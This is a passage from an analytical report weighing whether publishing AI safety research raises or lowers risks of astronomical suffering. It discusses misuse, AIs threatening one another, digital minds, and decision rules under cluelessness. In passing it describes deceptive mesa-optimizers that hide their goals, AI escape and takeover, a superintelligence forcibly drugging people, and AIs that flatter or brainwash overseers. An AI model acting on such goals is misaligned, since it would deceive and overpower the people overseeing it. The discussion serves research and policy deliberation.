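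The best reply is that misuse is easier for society to prevent than takeover. Whether anyone misuses an AGI depends on who has access, what they want and who is watching them, but institutions can do little to stop a powerful AI that seizes control suddenly. Measures such as outside risk assessments and less competition between developers could reduce both dangers. DiGiovanni also suggests that malevolent people may be easier to stop than misaligned AIs, because people's behaviour is easier to predict. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that alignment techniques could be worth using even if they inevitably made misuse more likely, depending on how much each risk changed.

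This reply applies less well to the people who could do the most harm. Outside assessments and access controls can stop a criminal who wants to use a company's model, but they may not stop a government that controls both the company and its regulator. Such a government could force the developers to retrain the system.

### Threats and conflict between AIs

Threatening to torture simulated minds could win concessions from an AI that cares about those minds, but not from one that is indifferent to suffering. This is why Byrnes counted threats among the risks of ambitious value alignment. Research on value learning could increase this risk by making compassionate AIs more common. Research on bargaining could affect it more directly, by changing how AIs make threats and respond to them.

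For one encounter between two AIs, the expected suffering from threats is

P(threat) × P(refusal, if threatened) × P(carried out, if refused) × S,

where S is the amount of suffering threatened. Concern for suffering affects the first two probabilities in opposite ways. It makes threats more attractive, but it also makes the AI more likely to give in, and a threat that succeeds need not cause any suffering. The danger is greatest when threats work often enough to be worth making and still fail often enough to cause great harm.

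DiGiovanni argues that capable AIs might carry out threats even though doing so usually leaves both sides worse off, just as humans fight wars despite having the same good reason to avoid them. A state may bluff about its strength, or commit to a threat to make it believable and then be unable to back down. Such problems could also arise between AIs that reason well and don't want to cause suffering. Training might make matters worse by favouring spiteful or vengeful preferences, as evolution sometimes has, or by leading AIs to imitate vengeful people.

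DiGiovanni, Clifton and Martin published a series of posts in 2022 on when technical work to reduce such conflict makes a difference. The work can help only if AIs would sometimes fight despite what they would lose, and if ordinary progress in alignment and capabilities would not solve the problem. Alignment might not be enough, because two AIs that are perfectly loyal to rival governments can still go to war. In his guide, DiGiovanni adds that the work deserves priority only if the problems are so difficult or obscure that people with other aims probably wouldn't solve them.

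One such problem is that AIs may disagree about what is fair. Suppose two of them must divide a resource, and one insists on equal shares while the other wants shares based on what each side invested. Either rule would avoid a fight if both accepted it, but they may fight if each holds to its own. Companies that train their systems separately could create this situation without noticing. A paper that proposed a common rule might help prevent it, but only if the companies knew about the rule, so the paper would have to be shared with them.

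Baumann proposes surrogate goals as a way to reduce the harm from threats. Developers would train an AI to care about some harmless event as much as it cares about whatever others might threaten. A threatener could then target the harmless event, and if bargaining broke down, carrying out the threat would hurt nobody. Yudkowsky rejects a similar decoy in his discussion of sign flips because the AI would have a reason to remove it. An AI with a surrogate goal has some reason to keep it, since it draws threats away from what the AI originally cared about. The method still depends on threateners finding the new target as useful as the old one.

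Research on bargaining can also backfire. Some of it is about agents that can read each other's programs, which lets them prove to each other what they will do. An AI that can prove it will keep a promise can probably also prove it will carry out a threat.

Even a policy of never giving in to threats has uncertain effects. Suppose an AI faces a threat in 10% of encounters and refuses 20% of those threats, so it refuses a threat in 2% of encounters. Its developers are then persuaded by a paper to make it refuse every threat. If others learn of this and make threats in only 1% of encounters, refused threats fall from 2% to 1% of encounters. If threats fall only to 5%, refused threats rise to 5%. The result depends on how well threateners understand the policy and whether they believe it.

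DiGiovanni still considers research on cooperation between AIs arguably more robust than alignment research for reducing s-risks. Cooperation research aims at a specific cause of extreme suffering, and far fewer people work on it. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published his guide, also does this research. His argument is strongest for work that helps AIs reach agreements, and weaker for methods that let an AI commit to any course of action.

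### Digital minds

Artificial minds could suffer even if people kept control of AI, avoided tyranny and prevented war between AIs. Their welfare would then depend on human values, which currently give them little protection. According to MINT Lab's *AI Welfare*, a review of recent research, major policy documents such as the Paris AI Action Summit statement barely mention digital minds, and some American states have moved to ban legal personhood for AI.

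In *The moral blind spot in AI governance*, Leighton and Veldran consider what could happen if an AI escaped human control but remained aligned with flawed human values. It might pursue measures of success that leave out suffering, replicate lives that contain severe and chronic suffering, or expand factory farming. It might also create digital suffering as a by-product of other work. Listing these scenarios does not show how likely they are.

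DiGiovanni compares the possible treatment of digital minds to slavery. Slaveholders permitted suffering because they gave little weight to their victims' interests, though apart from physical punishments they generally did not aim to cause it. A civilisation spread across many galaxies might likewise use vast numbers of digital minds for computational work. People would probably design minds that didn't suffer if they could easily do so and the minds still worked well, but those who cared little about the minds might not bother if it was difficult or expensive. Greater concern for digital minds could also increase suffering, because people who valued digital lives might create many more of them, and some could be miserable.

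Alignment research might harm digital minds more directly. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that aligning an AI could itself mistreat it. Their concern covers any system with a non-negligible chance of having interests that matter morally. Their example is Emma, an imaginary computer emulation of a human brain that a company creates by combining brain scans from thousands of volunteers. At first, her mind is too disordered for clear beliefs or desires. After the equivalent of several million years of trial and error, she is in a state like dreaming or psychosis and plausibly has emotions. She becomes coherent after roughly another million years, and the company then begins the safety tests that regulators require.

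Bradley and Saad use Emma's treatment to raise ten ethical challenges about wrongs such as deception, wrongful destruction and inflicting suffering. Confinement, surveillance and changing a system's goals are standard safety techniques, but doing these things to a person would normally need a strong justification. *AI Welfare Risks*, a paper accepted by the journal *Philosophical Studies*, argues that reinforcement learning and restrictions on behaviour could also harm more familiar kinds of AI in the near future, which creates a partial conflict between AI welfare and safety.

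Papers on training, containment or deceptive testing could therefore contribute to this risk. Suffering in one laboratory would not be an s-risk by itself. But developing an advanced AI costs far more than running it, so a company has a strong incentive to run many copies after training. If a method from these papers left those copies suffering, or if harmful practices became standard, the total suffering could be enormous.

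One reply is that an AI takeover might be even worse for other AIs. The forum post *How do AI welfare and AI safety interact* attributes this view to the researcher Carl Shulman. An AI that seized power would not necessarily care about other artificial minds, and it could create them as workers, just as a careless human civilisation might. Preventing a takeover could therefore protect AIs as well as people.

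Safety and welfare research can also help each other. *Understand, align, cooperate* argues that many of the best measures for protecting AI systems would also protect people, and that focusing on conflicts between the two could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Interpretability, for instance, might help researchers detect both dangerous goals and signs of distress. An AI that wanted to do its work would also need less confinement. But training it to want the work raises one of Bradley and Saad's concerns, that changing someone's goals to make them useful can be wrong. Rather than build unaligned AI, they would prefer to delay systems that may merit moral consideration until researchers have dealt with these problems, and they think alignment researchers may well find solutions.

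### How directly a single paper could affect each risk

Misuse is the way a single paper could most directly lead to more suffering. Someone with access to a model can apply a published technique without waiting for a new field to develop or for an international agreement. The harm would become astronomical only if the technique also worked on far more powerful systems and helped a cruel person gain lasting control. A paper on a general way of steering AI goals is more likely to contribute to that outcome than a paper on robustness.

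A training method could affect digital minds almost as quickly, because a developer might use it on thousands of systems soon after reading about it. This matters only if those systems can suffer, and nobody can currently tell whether they can. A later method might also replace the first one before anyone creates digital minds on a very large scale.

More has to happen before a paper on threats or bargaining matters: several powerful AIs must exist, their developers must adopt the idea, and the AIs must keep following it under pressure. But few people work on the subject, so one paper could make up a larger share of what developers know. It could also do harm if only one side adopts its proposal.

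The link between a single paper and survival is the least direct. A typical paper changes the probability of extinction only slightly, and whether that change adds to suffering depends on what people and uncontrolled AIs would do with the future. Leaving out a method or a dangerous detail cannot remove this risk, because the risk comes from the paper helping to prevent extinction.

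## The case that much safety research can be published on any plausible view

Steven Byrnes accepts that a safety paper can do harm, but in his 2021 exchange with St. Jules he argued that safety research probably reduces s-risks on balance, and that authors can publish much of it without settling the disputes about near misses, survival and population ethics. He declared a conflict of interest and reminded St. Jules of it four days later. According to *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, he became an AGI safety researcher that year, first independently and later at Astera. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he adds that some of his colleagues at Astera are trying to build AGI, and that they don't all share his view of the danger. Readers can check his arguments, but his estimate of how much research is harmless is a personal judgement,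 so the conflict matters more for the estimate.

### Why better aim might help

The near-miss argument applies mostly to research that moves an AI from random goals to roughly human ones. Byrnes thought obvious techniques would get developers that far even if the safety field had never existed. The resulting AI would pursue something "weirdly and vaguely related" to what its makers want, without trying to do what they want. He thought that aligning such an AI well would reduce both extinction risk and s-risk.

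Byrnes compared this to a game of darts. The bullseye is an AI with the goals its programmers wanted, and it scores very high because nearly everyone wants peace and prosperity and almost nobody wants astronomical suffering. Some other parts of the board have very negative scores and represent AIs whose goals vaguely resemble the intended ones. Hitting the wall scores zero, because a paperclip maximizer would have no interest in conscious minds, except possibly its own. A player who always hits the wall might do better not to practise, since slightly better aim could land a dart in a negative area. But Byrnes thought it would be easy to hit the board, and a player who can already do that should practise to get closer to the bullseye.

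St. Jules was not convinced that practice would help even then. Earlier, he had described a continuum between random and well-aimed systems, and Byrnes had numbered well-aimed systems 1, roughly aimed ones 2 and random ones 3. Byrnes had asked whether St. Jules doubted that outcomes between 2 and 3 were unlikely, or that moving from 2 towards 1 would probably reduce s-risk. St. Jules doubted both. The description of a roughly aimed system could fit any point between the two ends, so it didn't show where research would switch from raising s-risk to lowering it. St. Jules asked why research that raised s-risk near one end would not raise it near the other for the same reasons, and Byrnes answered with the dartboard analogy.

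The dartboard analogy doesn't specify where the bad areas are. In Tomasik's SignFlip example, a single reversed sign separates the best AI from the worst, which would put the worst area right beside the bullseye. Better aim would then help only if it made developers less likely to hit that area as well as more likely to hit the centre. The scores also depend on the player's values. Someone who cares only about suffering would score the bullseye about the same as the wall, and would find practice worthwhile only if it made hitting the bad areas less likely or made those areas less bad.

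Failing to control AI could also lead to suffering. Tomasik and DiGiovanni think uncontrolled AIs might run simulations that suffer, and if they would, there is more reason to do safety research. Byrnes's exception for the AI's own mind could matter too. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, he says he expects the kind of AGI he studies to be conscious even if its developers try to avoid it. If it could also suffer, many copies of a paperclip maximizer might suffer a great deal without ever creating another kind of mind.

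### How the argument depends on the type of AI

Byrnes warned in 2021 that his claim about hitting the board was somewhat specific to the type of AGI he considers most likely, which he calls "brain-like" AGI. It would learn a model of the world, plan with it, and learn its goals from a reward function its programmers write. Its goals would therefore start from something the programmers had chosen, even if they chose badly.

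Byrnes gave an exception, the "deceptive mesa-optimizer", which is a system that acquires its own goal during training and hides it by behaving as its developers want. Even after reasonable efforts to prevent it, the goal might be as arbitrary as making its field of view all white. For such systems, missing the board remains a serious possibility, and he acknowledged that people who expect them might reach a different conclusion. Experiments on trained models provide some evidence about which kind of system developers are likely to get.

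Byrnes's more recent work makes the question harder even for brain-like AGI. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he predicts that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, will be ruthless unless researchers find new techniques. He thinks a system that searches for the most effective way to achieve its objective would turn "it's good if the human is happy" into a drive to maximise the probability that the human is happy, and might then drug people by force. He doesn't think current language models are ruthless like this, because they get most of their abilities by imitating people, but he doubts that imitation alone can produce superintelligence.

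This AI's goal is still on the board, since it concerns human happiness. But Byrnes expects the AI to cause human extinction, and in his notes on social drives he calls the future that would follow "pointless". An AI whose goal is on the board could therefore cause about as little suffering as one whose goal hit the wall. If rough aim usually has this result, better aim has less suffering to prevent and could make things worse, as St. Jules feared. So the claim that developers will hit the board is not enough to show that safety research reduces s-risk.

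Byrnes doesn't assume that better aim alone will remove s-risk. One of his proposals is to give an AGI a version of human sympathy, so that it gets a positive reward when it thinks a friend feels pleasure and a negative one when it thinks a friend is in distress. People have the reverse drive towards their enemies, and he suggests leaving that out by making the AGI treat everyone as a friend. This might not be simple, because removing spite completely could interfere with the AGI's ability to simulate other people's feelings. He also says that a complete alignment plan would need "extra protections against s-risk".

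### Two categories of publication

On the last day of the exchange, Byrnes suggested that he and St. Jules were arguing past each other. He wrote that some safety publications do good under some plausible combinations of beliefs and values and no harm under any, so authors can simply publish them. Other publications do good under some plausible combinations but harm under others, so authors need to consider the tradeoffs or look for changes that remove the risk. This report calls the first category beneficial-or-harmless and the second mixed.

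To define them more exactly, let V be the set of plausible combinations of beliefs and values. For each combination v in V, let E_v(p) be the expected effect of publishing paper p rather than withholding it, as judged by someone who holds v. The paper is beneficial-or-harmless if

E_v(p) ≥ 0 for every v in V, and E_v(p) > 0 for at least one.

It is mixed if

E_v(p) > 0 for some v in V, and E_v(p) < 0 for others.

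Because E_v(p) is an expected effect, a beneficial-or-harmless paper can still turn out badly. It only has to be good or neutral in expectation on every plausible view.

The table gives invented scores for three papers under each of three views. People who hold the first two views expect developers to produce roughly aimed systems by default. People who hold the third expect systems with random goals, and think such systems would cause little suffering.

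| Paper | Upside-focused, expects rough aim | Downside-focused, expects rough aim | Downside-focused, expects random goals | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A test that catches reversed signs | +2 | +5 | 0 | Beneficial-or-harmless |
| A way to stop an AI escaping from its operators | +6 | +3 | −1 | Mixed |
| A general method for learning human values | +8 | +2 | −9 | Mixed |

On the random-goals view, stopping an escape does slight harm because it preserves a human future that may contain more suffering. The value-learning method does much more harm because it could turn a failure with little suffering into a near miss. Both papers count as mixed, even though the value-learning paper is nine times as harmful on that view. The Pareto criterion in economics has the same drawback. It approves a change only if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, so one small loss is enough for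 a change to fail.

### The flipped bit, the board game and the firefighter

Byrnes pointed to research on flipped bits and sign errors to show that some publications are beneficial or harmless. He thought it clearly better for somebody to think about these errors than for nobody to, even though the researcher might do a poor job or publish something dangerous.

St. Jules agreed that learning about sign flips had been useful to him and said it had changed how he acted, but one of its main effects was to make him less sure about almost every other intervention. He wasn't especially worried about cosmic rays, which seemed unlikely to cause a disaster and easy to guard against, but he argued that such considerations tend to move other papers into the mixed category. Once people know that a sign flip could turn an aligned AI into one that maximises suffering, they have a reason to worry about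 any paper that helps developers build an aligned AI.

St. Jules had argued more generally that without strong evidence or feedback, researchers' judgements about what makes AI safer may be arbitrary or biased. Byrnes answered by imagining two equally skilled teams who each have an hour to prepare for a complicated new board game. One team studies the rulebook and plans, while the other throws the rulebook away and watches television. Neither team gets feedback before the game, and the first team's plans might backfire. Byrnes would still bet on the first team, because planning doesn't have to be very good to be better than no planning.

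The analogy supports doing research more than publishing it. Both teams agree on what counts as winning, and the team that studies can keep its plans to itself. A published paper reaches people with other aims. St. Jules gave the example of someone who doesn't care about s-risks but publishes an idea that is useful to people who do. Publishing the idea might draw attention away from the author's own priorities, or it might lead to more cooperation. St. Jules didn't think the author could assume the overall effect was good.

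Byrnes would go ahead with a project that had a clear, specific and strong benefit unless it also had a comparably clear, specific and strong risk. He added that researchers must first try hard to think of such a risk. A firefighter, for example, keeps hosing a burning wall despite the vague risk that anything could happen if it gets wet. Byrnes suspected that St. Jules gave up on judging a project as soon as it had any possible downside, though he admitted this was a caricature.

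St. Jules replied that he had comparable risks in mind. For example, reducing incidental s-risks might increase agential ones, and preventing extinction might increase either kind. So the two agreed that a strong case for harm should make an author hesitate, but they disagreed about how often such a case exists.

Byrnes's firefighter rule is also more lenient than the definition of a beneficial-or-harmless paper, because it lets an author ignore vague or far-fetched harms, while a paper fails the definition if its expected effect is even slightly negative on one plausible view. One could write the rule as E_v(p) ≥ −ε, where ε is the largest expected harm the author is willing to ignore. The paper on preventing escapes would pass if ε were 1. But the views in the table don't share a unit, so choosing one ε for all of them would be arbitrary, and a harm that looks small to the author might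 be enormous to someone with downside-focused values.

St. Jules said that he didn't really distinguish between direct and indirect effects, and Byrnes later agreed that both matter equally. But St. Jules also suggested that effects that depend on a long chain of events may deserve less weight, because the chain can break and may have unnoticed effects in the other direction. If each step has an even chance of happening, an effect that needs two steps keeps a quarter of its weight, while one that needs six keeps a sixty-fourth. This discount strengthens the case for publishing a test that catches sign errors, because the test could prevent a disaster fairly directly but would do harm only through a longer chain. It helps the case for publishing a general value-learning method less, because developers must adopt the method and the resulting AI must gain power before either a good outcome or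 a near miss can follow, so both effects lose about the same weight.

### How much research is in each category

One example is enough to show that some publications are beneficial or harmless. Byrnes also made the much larger claim that most, but not all, technical safety work falls in this category. He thought St. Jules would put almost all of it in the mixed category, and St. Jules agreed that this was the crux of their disagreement.

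The nearest thing to evidence in the exchange was a remark St. Jules quoted from Luke Muehlhauser, who worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser said that whenever he investigated the long-term effects of an AI-related intervention, he found it nearly as likely to do harm as good, so he mostly supported efforts to build knowledge and train people. Byrnes pointed out that Muehlhauser was talking about governance, and said he would not be surprised if many more projects were mixed in that field. St. Jules agreed that this was fair. Muehlhauser's experience is therefore of little use for estimating the share of technical papers that are mixed.

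How much safety research can be published depends partly on how much of it contributes to ambitious value alignment, which St. Jules thought was hard to separate in practice from the rest of the field. He also doubted that researchers would reach a strong and justified consensus when it mattered most, since they disagree about ethics and about how likely the worst outcomes are. Byrnes answered that without the research nobody would come up with the good ideas, and that one of its main goals is to produce clear and rigorous arguments. His answer is a better defence of papers that argue against a dangerous approach than of papers that describe how to carry it out, because developers can use a method and ignore the accompanying advice.

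Byrnes also questioned whether anyone was still working on ambitious value alignment. He cited Rohin Shah and Paul Christiano, who had said that narrower aims were better, but he later added a note calling his claim an overstatement. In his introduction to brain-like AGI safety, he puts ambitious value learning in the same broad group as helpful assistants that accept correction and systems that carry out limited tasks. In each case, developers choose what they want the AGI to do and try to make it do that. A paper on how to give an AGI a chosen goal could help with any of these projects, which supports St. Jules's view that they are hard to separate.

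### Who decides which views are plausible

St. Jules proposed testing for possible tradeoffs by asking, "Could a reasonable person disagree?" He assumes the answer is yes until somebody has worked through the details and shown that disagreement would be unreasonable. So the author has to show that a suspected harm is not a serious concern, whereas under Byrnes's firefighter rule the critic has to describe a specific and serious harm. St. Jules and Byrnes could therefore agree on everything known about a paper and still classify it differently.

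A paper's category depends heavily on which views are in V. Without the random-goals view, all three papers in the table would be beneficial-or-harmless. If V kept that view and added the view that human survival leads to far more suffering than an AI takeover, even the sign test might do slight harm, because it could prevent an accident that would have killed everyone. Adding views to V can turn a beneficial-or-harmless paper into a mixed one, but never the reverse. Perhaps no paper would be beneficial-or-harmless if V included every imaginable view, while any paper the author expected to do good would be if V included only the author's own view.

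It matters, too, that the table treats people as certain about what developers will produce. Someone with downside-focused values might instead think there is a probability r that AIs will have random goals, and 1 − r that they will be roughly aimed. By the scores in the table, the expected effect of the value-learning method for this person is

2(1 − r) − 9r = 2 − 11r,

which is negative only if r is greater than about 18%. For the paper on preventing escapes, the expected effect is 3 − 4r, which is negative only if r is greater than 75%. If all reasonable people with these values put r at 10%, both papers would be beneficial-or-harmless. At 30%, the value-learning method would do harm on their view and the other paper would not. An author doesn't have to satisfy someone who is certain of the worst case unless that certainty is itself plausible.

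### Gloor's argument from downside-focused values

In 2018, Gloor reached a conclusion close to Byrnes's, although he was writing specifically for people with downside-focused values. He thought they should probably support AI alignment, particularly if researchers took certain precautions.

Unlike Byrnes, he didn't assume that an AI with random goals would cause little suffering. Such an AI might create suffering minds as workers or in simulations, and if it didn't care about suffering, it would do so even for a slight benefit. A compassionate AI would give up some efficiency to avoid suffering, for instance by running fewer or less detailed simulations. Alignment could therefore reduce suffering even if developers would otherwise build an AI with random goals, and the value-learning method might deserve a positive score in every column of the table.

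Gloor also thought that most flawed attempts at alignment would cause about as much suffering as a typical unaligned AI, but that a few could be much worse. Because people value conscious life, an AI with human values might also create minds whose suffering nobody had thought to care about, such as animals in simulations of nature or characters in elaborate games. Overall, he expected alignment research to be roughly neutral or slightly positive if researchers paid little attention to the worst outcomes, and strongly positive if they took great care to avoid them. He had no principled way to assign probabilities to these outcomes.

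He recommended several precautions:

- Researchers should favour the approaches that are safest against particularly bad failures, and look for methods that fail gracefully.
- AI systems should accept correction, so that people have more time to find flaws.
- An AI that relies on human approval should consider what its overseer would decide after thinking for a very long time, and not just the overseer's immediate reaction.
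- Developers should consider first building a low-impact AI that makes the world more stable and helps prevent arms races.
- Early and possibly flawed designs should not attempt to specify human values in full, which is also Yudkowsky's advice.
- Researchers should study bargaining and decision theory, so that AI systems can reach outcomes that benefit all sides.

He also strongly recommended policy work to prevent rushed development.

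Some of these precautions may be hard to follow or carry risks of their own. A system that accepts correction can also accept worse goals from a cruel operator, and research on bargaining can make threats more credible. Byrnes writes in his 2026 notes that he does not know how to make a ruthless brain-like AGI pursue what an idealised version of humanity would want. He also expects that an AGI seeking immediate approval would flatter people, and that one seeking their eventual approval would brainwash them. An AGI that considered what an overseer would decide after long thought might avoid both problems, but only if developers could make it care about the answer.

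Gloor expected people with upside-focused and downside-focused values to favour mostly the same methods, as long as they were not under great time pressure. The scenario Byrnes plans for in 2026 does not meet this condition, because one group has already built a powerful brain-like AGI and others will do the same within a year or two, or perhaps within months. Developers in that position might have little time to build a low-impact system first.

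By 2023, Gloor was more cautious about whether alignment work raises or lowers s-risk, though he thought his earlier discussion still covered the most important considerations. In *AI alignment researchers may have a comparative advantage*, he argues that alignment probably affects s-risk less, in either direction, than measures aimed directly at it. A research community could therefore work on both and reduce s-risk overall. He thinks this approach is most likely to be right if the direct measures will work when they matter and further study of alignment's effect on s-risk would teach people little.

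On the table's scale, a project that scored +10 on the random-goals view and did no harm on the others would more than offset the value-learning method's −9. The two together would be beneficial-or-harmless, but the value-learning paper would still be mixed, and its author could count on the other project only if somebody carried it out.

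## How to decide when the overall effect of a paper is unknown

A mixed paper does good on some plausible views and harm on others. Deciding whether to publish it is hardest when the author has serious reasons on both sides and no justified way to weigh them against each other, a problem philosophers call cluelessness.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves argues that most ignorance about the future is harmless. She imagines stopping on her way home to help an old lady across the road. This shifts other people's journeys by a few seconds, which can change which child a couple conceives that day. Everything that child goes on to do depends partly on her decision to stop, and probably matters more than the help itself. These effects don't cancel out in reality. If they were independent and equally likely to be good or bad, a hundred times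 as many effects would typically produce a total ten times as large.

The unforeseeable effects of helping an old lady across the road cancel in expectation. Helping her could lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but it is equally plausible that not helping her would. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks people can ignore it. Her argument relies on some version of the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no more reason to believe one than another. The unrestricted principle contradicts itself. It gives a book of unknown colour a one-half chance of being red if the options are "red" and "not red", but a much smaller chance if the options are all the colours. Greaves thinks a restricted version must be right, though nobody knows exactly how to state it. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) disputes her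 distinction between simple and complex cluelessness and argues that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

We face complex cluelessness when we have some reasons to think one act would have much better long-run effects, different reasons to think the alternative would, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that hands out bednets against malaria. Evaluators count the children it saves, but saving them also changes the size of the population. That could matter more than the direct benefit, and there are reasonable arguments both for and against a larger population. These arguments aren't symmetric, so we have no justification for treating them as equally strong.

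St. Jules thought that publishing value-learning research was a complex case. It might produce AIs that care about suffering, or it might produce near misses, and withholding the research is not an equally plausible way to cause one. He worried that the same uncertainty could apply to AGI safety as a whole, depending on how large the possible harms were.

Byrnes agreed that cluelessness is a real worry when there are strong cases for both benefit and harm. Under his firefighter rule, only a comparably clear harm can outweigh a clear benefit. A general method for learning human values is one of the harder cases even under this rule, because sign flips and threats are specific harms.

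### A worked example

Suppose a paper would prevent between 1 and 3 units of expected suffering and cause between 0 and 5. These ranges are invented, and they aren't error bars around a true value that more data would reveal. Each point in a range is the expected effect according to one set of probabilities that the evidence allows. Counting less suffering as positive, the net effect lies between

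1 − 5 = −4 and 3 − 0 = 3.

The paper could make things 4 units worse or 3 units better. If the author adds half a unit of benefit, the range becomes −3.5 to 3.5, and the sign is as unclear as before. St. Jules made this point about "sweetening" one side of a choice, which makes no difference when the improvement is much smaller than the uncertainty. Cluelessness therefore differs from a tie, which any small improvement to one side would break. Buridan's ass starves because it can't choose between two equally good options, but half a unit of extra hay on either side would have settled its choice.

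Now suppose the author edits the paper, so that it causes at most 0.5 units of suffering but prevents only 0.8 to 2.5. The net effect then lies between

0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and 2.5 − 0 = 2.5.

The paper's overall effect is now certain to be positive, even though the paper has lost some of its benefit. To get the same result without reducing the harm, the author would need to add more than 4 units of benefit, which is more than the original paper could provide at its best.

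The benefit and the harm may not vary independently. If both grow with the paper's influence, a paper with little influence might prevent 1 unit of harm and cause none, while a very influential one might prevent 3 and cause 5. The net effect would then lie between −2 and 1. The author still wouldn't know whether the paper would do more good than harm, but would know that this depended on its influence, and could look for evidence of how influential it would be.

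St. Jules suggested discounting long causal chains, although he and Byrnes thought indirect effects matter as much as direct ones. Such a discount could also change the result. If it applied only to the harm in this example, it would have to cut the harm to less than a fifth of its estimated size before the original paper did good throughout the range. The author could also count the same doubt twice. If the estimate of 5 units already allows for the chance that the chain breaks, only effects missing from the estimate could justify a further discount.

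### One best guess or many probabilities

The table applies three decision rules to the example. The best guesses are the midpoints of the ranges, and the last rule assumes that the paper helps some beings and hurts others.

| Rule | Original paper | With half a unit more benefit | Edited paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a single best guess | Withhold (−0.5) | Tie (0) | Publish (+1.4) |
| Act only if every admissible probability agrees | No verdict (−4 to 3) | No verdict (−3.5 to 3.5) | Publish (0.3 to 2.5) |
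| Set aside effects one cannot assess | No verdict | No verdict | Publish |

A single best guess always gives an answer, but that answer may depend on an arbitrary choice. At the midpoints, the original paper prevents 2 units of suffering and causes 2.5, so the author should withhold it. If the author instead guesses that it causes 1.5, the author should publish it. Nothing in the example favours one guess over the other.

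Greaves accepts that using a best guess may be right. People choose jobs, have children and give up caffeine on similarly inconclusive evidence, and most aren't paralysed by it. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, an essay that shares its title with her paper, replies that people understand everyday choices much better than effects on the whole future. He also answers the objection that a guess only has to be slightly better than chance to be worth following. He argues that there is no direct evidence that people's intuitions about total consequences are better than chance, and that these intuitions may reflect which considerations people happen to have come across. The same doubt applies to an author's feeling that his own paper will do good.

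DiGiovanni (2025) defends the second rule in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*. Under this rule, one option is better than another only if it has a higher expected value under every admissible set of probabilities. Publishing the edited paper is therefore better than withholding it. But the edited paper isn't better than the original, because at the most favourable estimates the original prevents 3 units of suffering and the edited one only 2.5. So the author should publish under this rule, but it doesn't determine which version.

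Greaves considers several ways to turn such disagreement into advice. A liberal criterion permits any option unless some alternative is better under every admissible probability, so the author may publish either version. A restrictive criterion forbids any option if some alternative is better under even one admissible probability, so here it forbids publishing either version and also forbids withholding the paper. Greaves finds a third approach more promising for explaining why these choices feel so uncomfortable. It implies that the author definitely shouldn't withhold the paper, but that there is no fact about whether publishing either version is permissible. None of the three approaches gives the author a reason to prefer the edited paper to the original.

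### Effects nobody has thought of

The ranges in the example cover only the effects the author has considered. DiGiovanni argues that they should be much wider because of what he calls unawareness. People haven't imagined some outcomes, and they describe many others too vaguely to value them. "Misaligned AI takes over" could mean that the AI fills space with paperclips, or that it leaves people 1% of the resources. He imagines one probability distribution that gives the paperclip future 80% and the shared future 20%, and another that reverses these numbers. If the paperclip future contained 2 units of suffering and the shared one 12, expected suffering would be 4 units under the first distribution and 10 under the second.

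DiGiovanni applies this to AI control research. In his model, such work might lower the chance that a rogue AI takes lasting control by two percentage points, or raise it by one, for instance by making companies complacent. He says he made these numbers up, which illustrates his point that nobody has good reason to choose narrower ranges. Even if the work lowered that chance, it could have other effects, such as making a war more likely. It also isn't clear that space settlement by people would be better than settlement by a misaligned AI. An intervention has to aim at the right outcome and achieve it without doing greater harm elsewhere.

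This is a serious problem for the edited paper. If effects its author hasn't considered could add or subtract 1 unit, the range widens from 0.3–2.5 to −0.7–3.5, and the sign is unclear again. The author could reply that unknown effects are a case of simple cluelessness and cancel out. DiGiovanni disagrees, because discovering one new effect is evidence about the kinds still to be discovered. Someone who has just learned that a sign flip could turn good alignment work into a disaster has some reason to suspect other such surprises. There may also be a bias in the other direction, since people who want to act may think more readily of reasons for acting.

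Critics object that ordinary decisions also involve crude models and unforeseen outcomes, yet nobody concludes that people are clueless about them. DiGiovanni answers that options become incomparable when their ranking depends on arbitrary ways of filling in the details, and he thinks this happens when we judge them by the impartial good but not in much simpler problems. A paper on sign errors raises both kinds of problem. Developers can check whether its test catches a reversed sign, but not how catching it affects suffering in the distant future.

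DiGiovanni's argument from unawareness supports withholding a paper no more than publishing it, because he concludes that impartial altruism gives nobody a justified preference for any action over any other. He adds that other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide people. An author who accepts the whole argument could therefore decide based on a promise to colleagues, for example, or a duty to warn users about a known fault. An author who rejects it and thinks a best guess is good enough should still look hard for remote considerations before guessing.

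### Setting aside what one cannot assess

In *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and colleagues try to recover some guidance by leaving out the consequences the decision-maker is clueless about. For example, a donor choosing between paying for malaria nets and granting a sick child's wish may have no idea which is better for the world in the long run, but the nets clearly do more for the people immediately affected. On this theory, that is still a reason to choose the nets, despite the uncertainty about everyone else.

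Bracketing doesn't let an author ignore the speculative harms and count only the benefits. It divides consequences by who they affect, or by where and when they occur. In its "top-down" form, the author looks for the largest groups of affected beings for whom the options can still be compared. Suppose the original paper in the example spares some beings and hurts others, and the author can't compare the options for both groups together. Publishing is better for the first group and withholding is better for the second, so bracketing doesn't settle which to choose. After editing the paper, the author can compare the options for everyone at once, without leaving out any consequences.

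The "bottom-up" form of bracketing first removes each individual for whom the comparison is unclear, then adds up the effects on the rest. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) defends this version. It could favour the original paper if identifiable beings benefited and it was unclear, for each of the others, whether they would gain or lose. But a paper about s-risk matters mainly because of beings who don't exist yet. If all of them drop out, only its effects on people alive today, such as users of current AI systems, remain. This is why bracketing tends to favour work with near-term benefits.

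Removing individuals one at a time can also produce a plainly wrong answer. For example, a paper might affect two beings. If one theory of AI is true, publishing it prevents 3 units of suffering for the first being and causes 2 for the second. If a rival theory is true, the effects are reversed. Total suffering falls by 1 unit either way. But if the probability of the first theory could be anything from 20% to 80%, the expected reduction in each being's suffering could be anything from −1 to 2 units, so bottom-up bracketing removes both beings and no longer recommends publishing. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down form for this reason. However, the top-down form can rank one option above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first. They don't consider this fatal, but an author choosing between publishing, editing and withholding would need another rule to break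 such a cycle.

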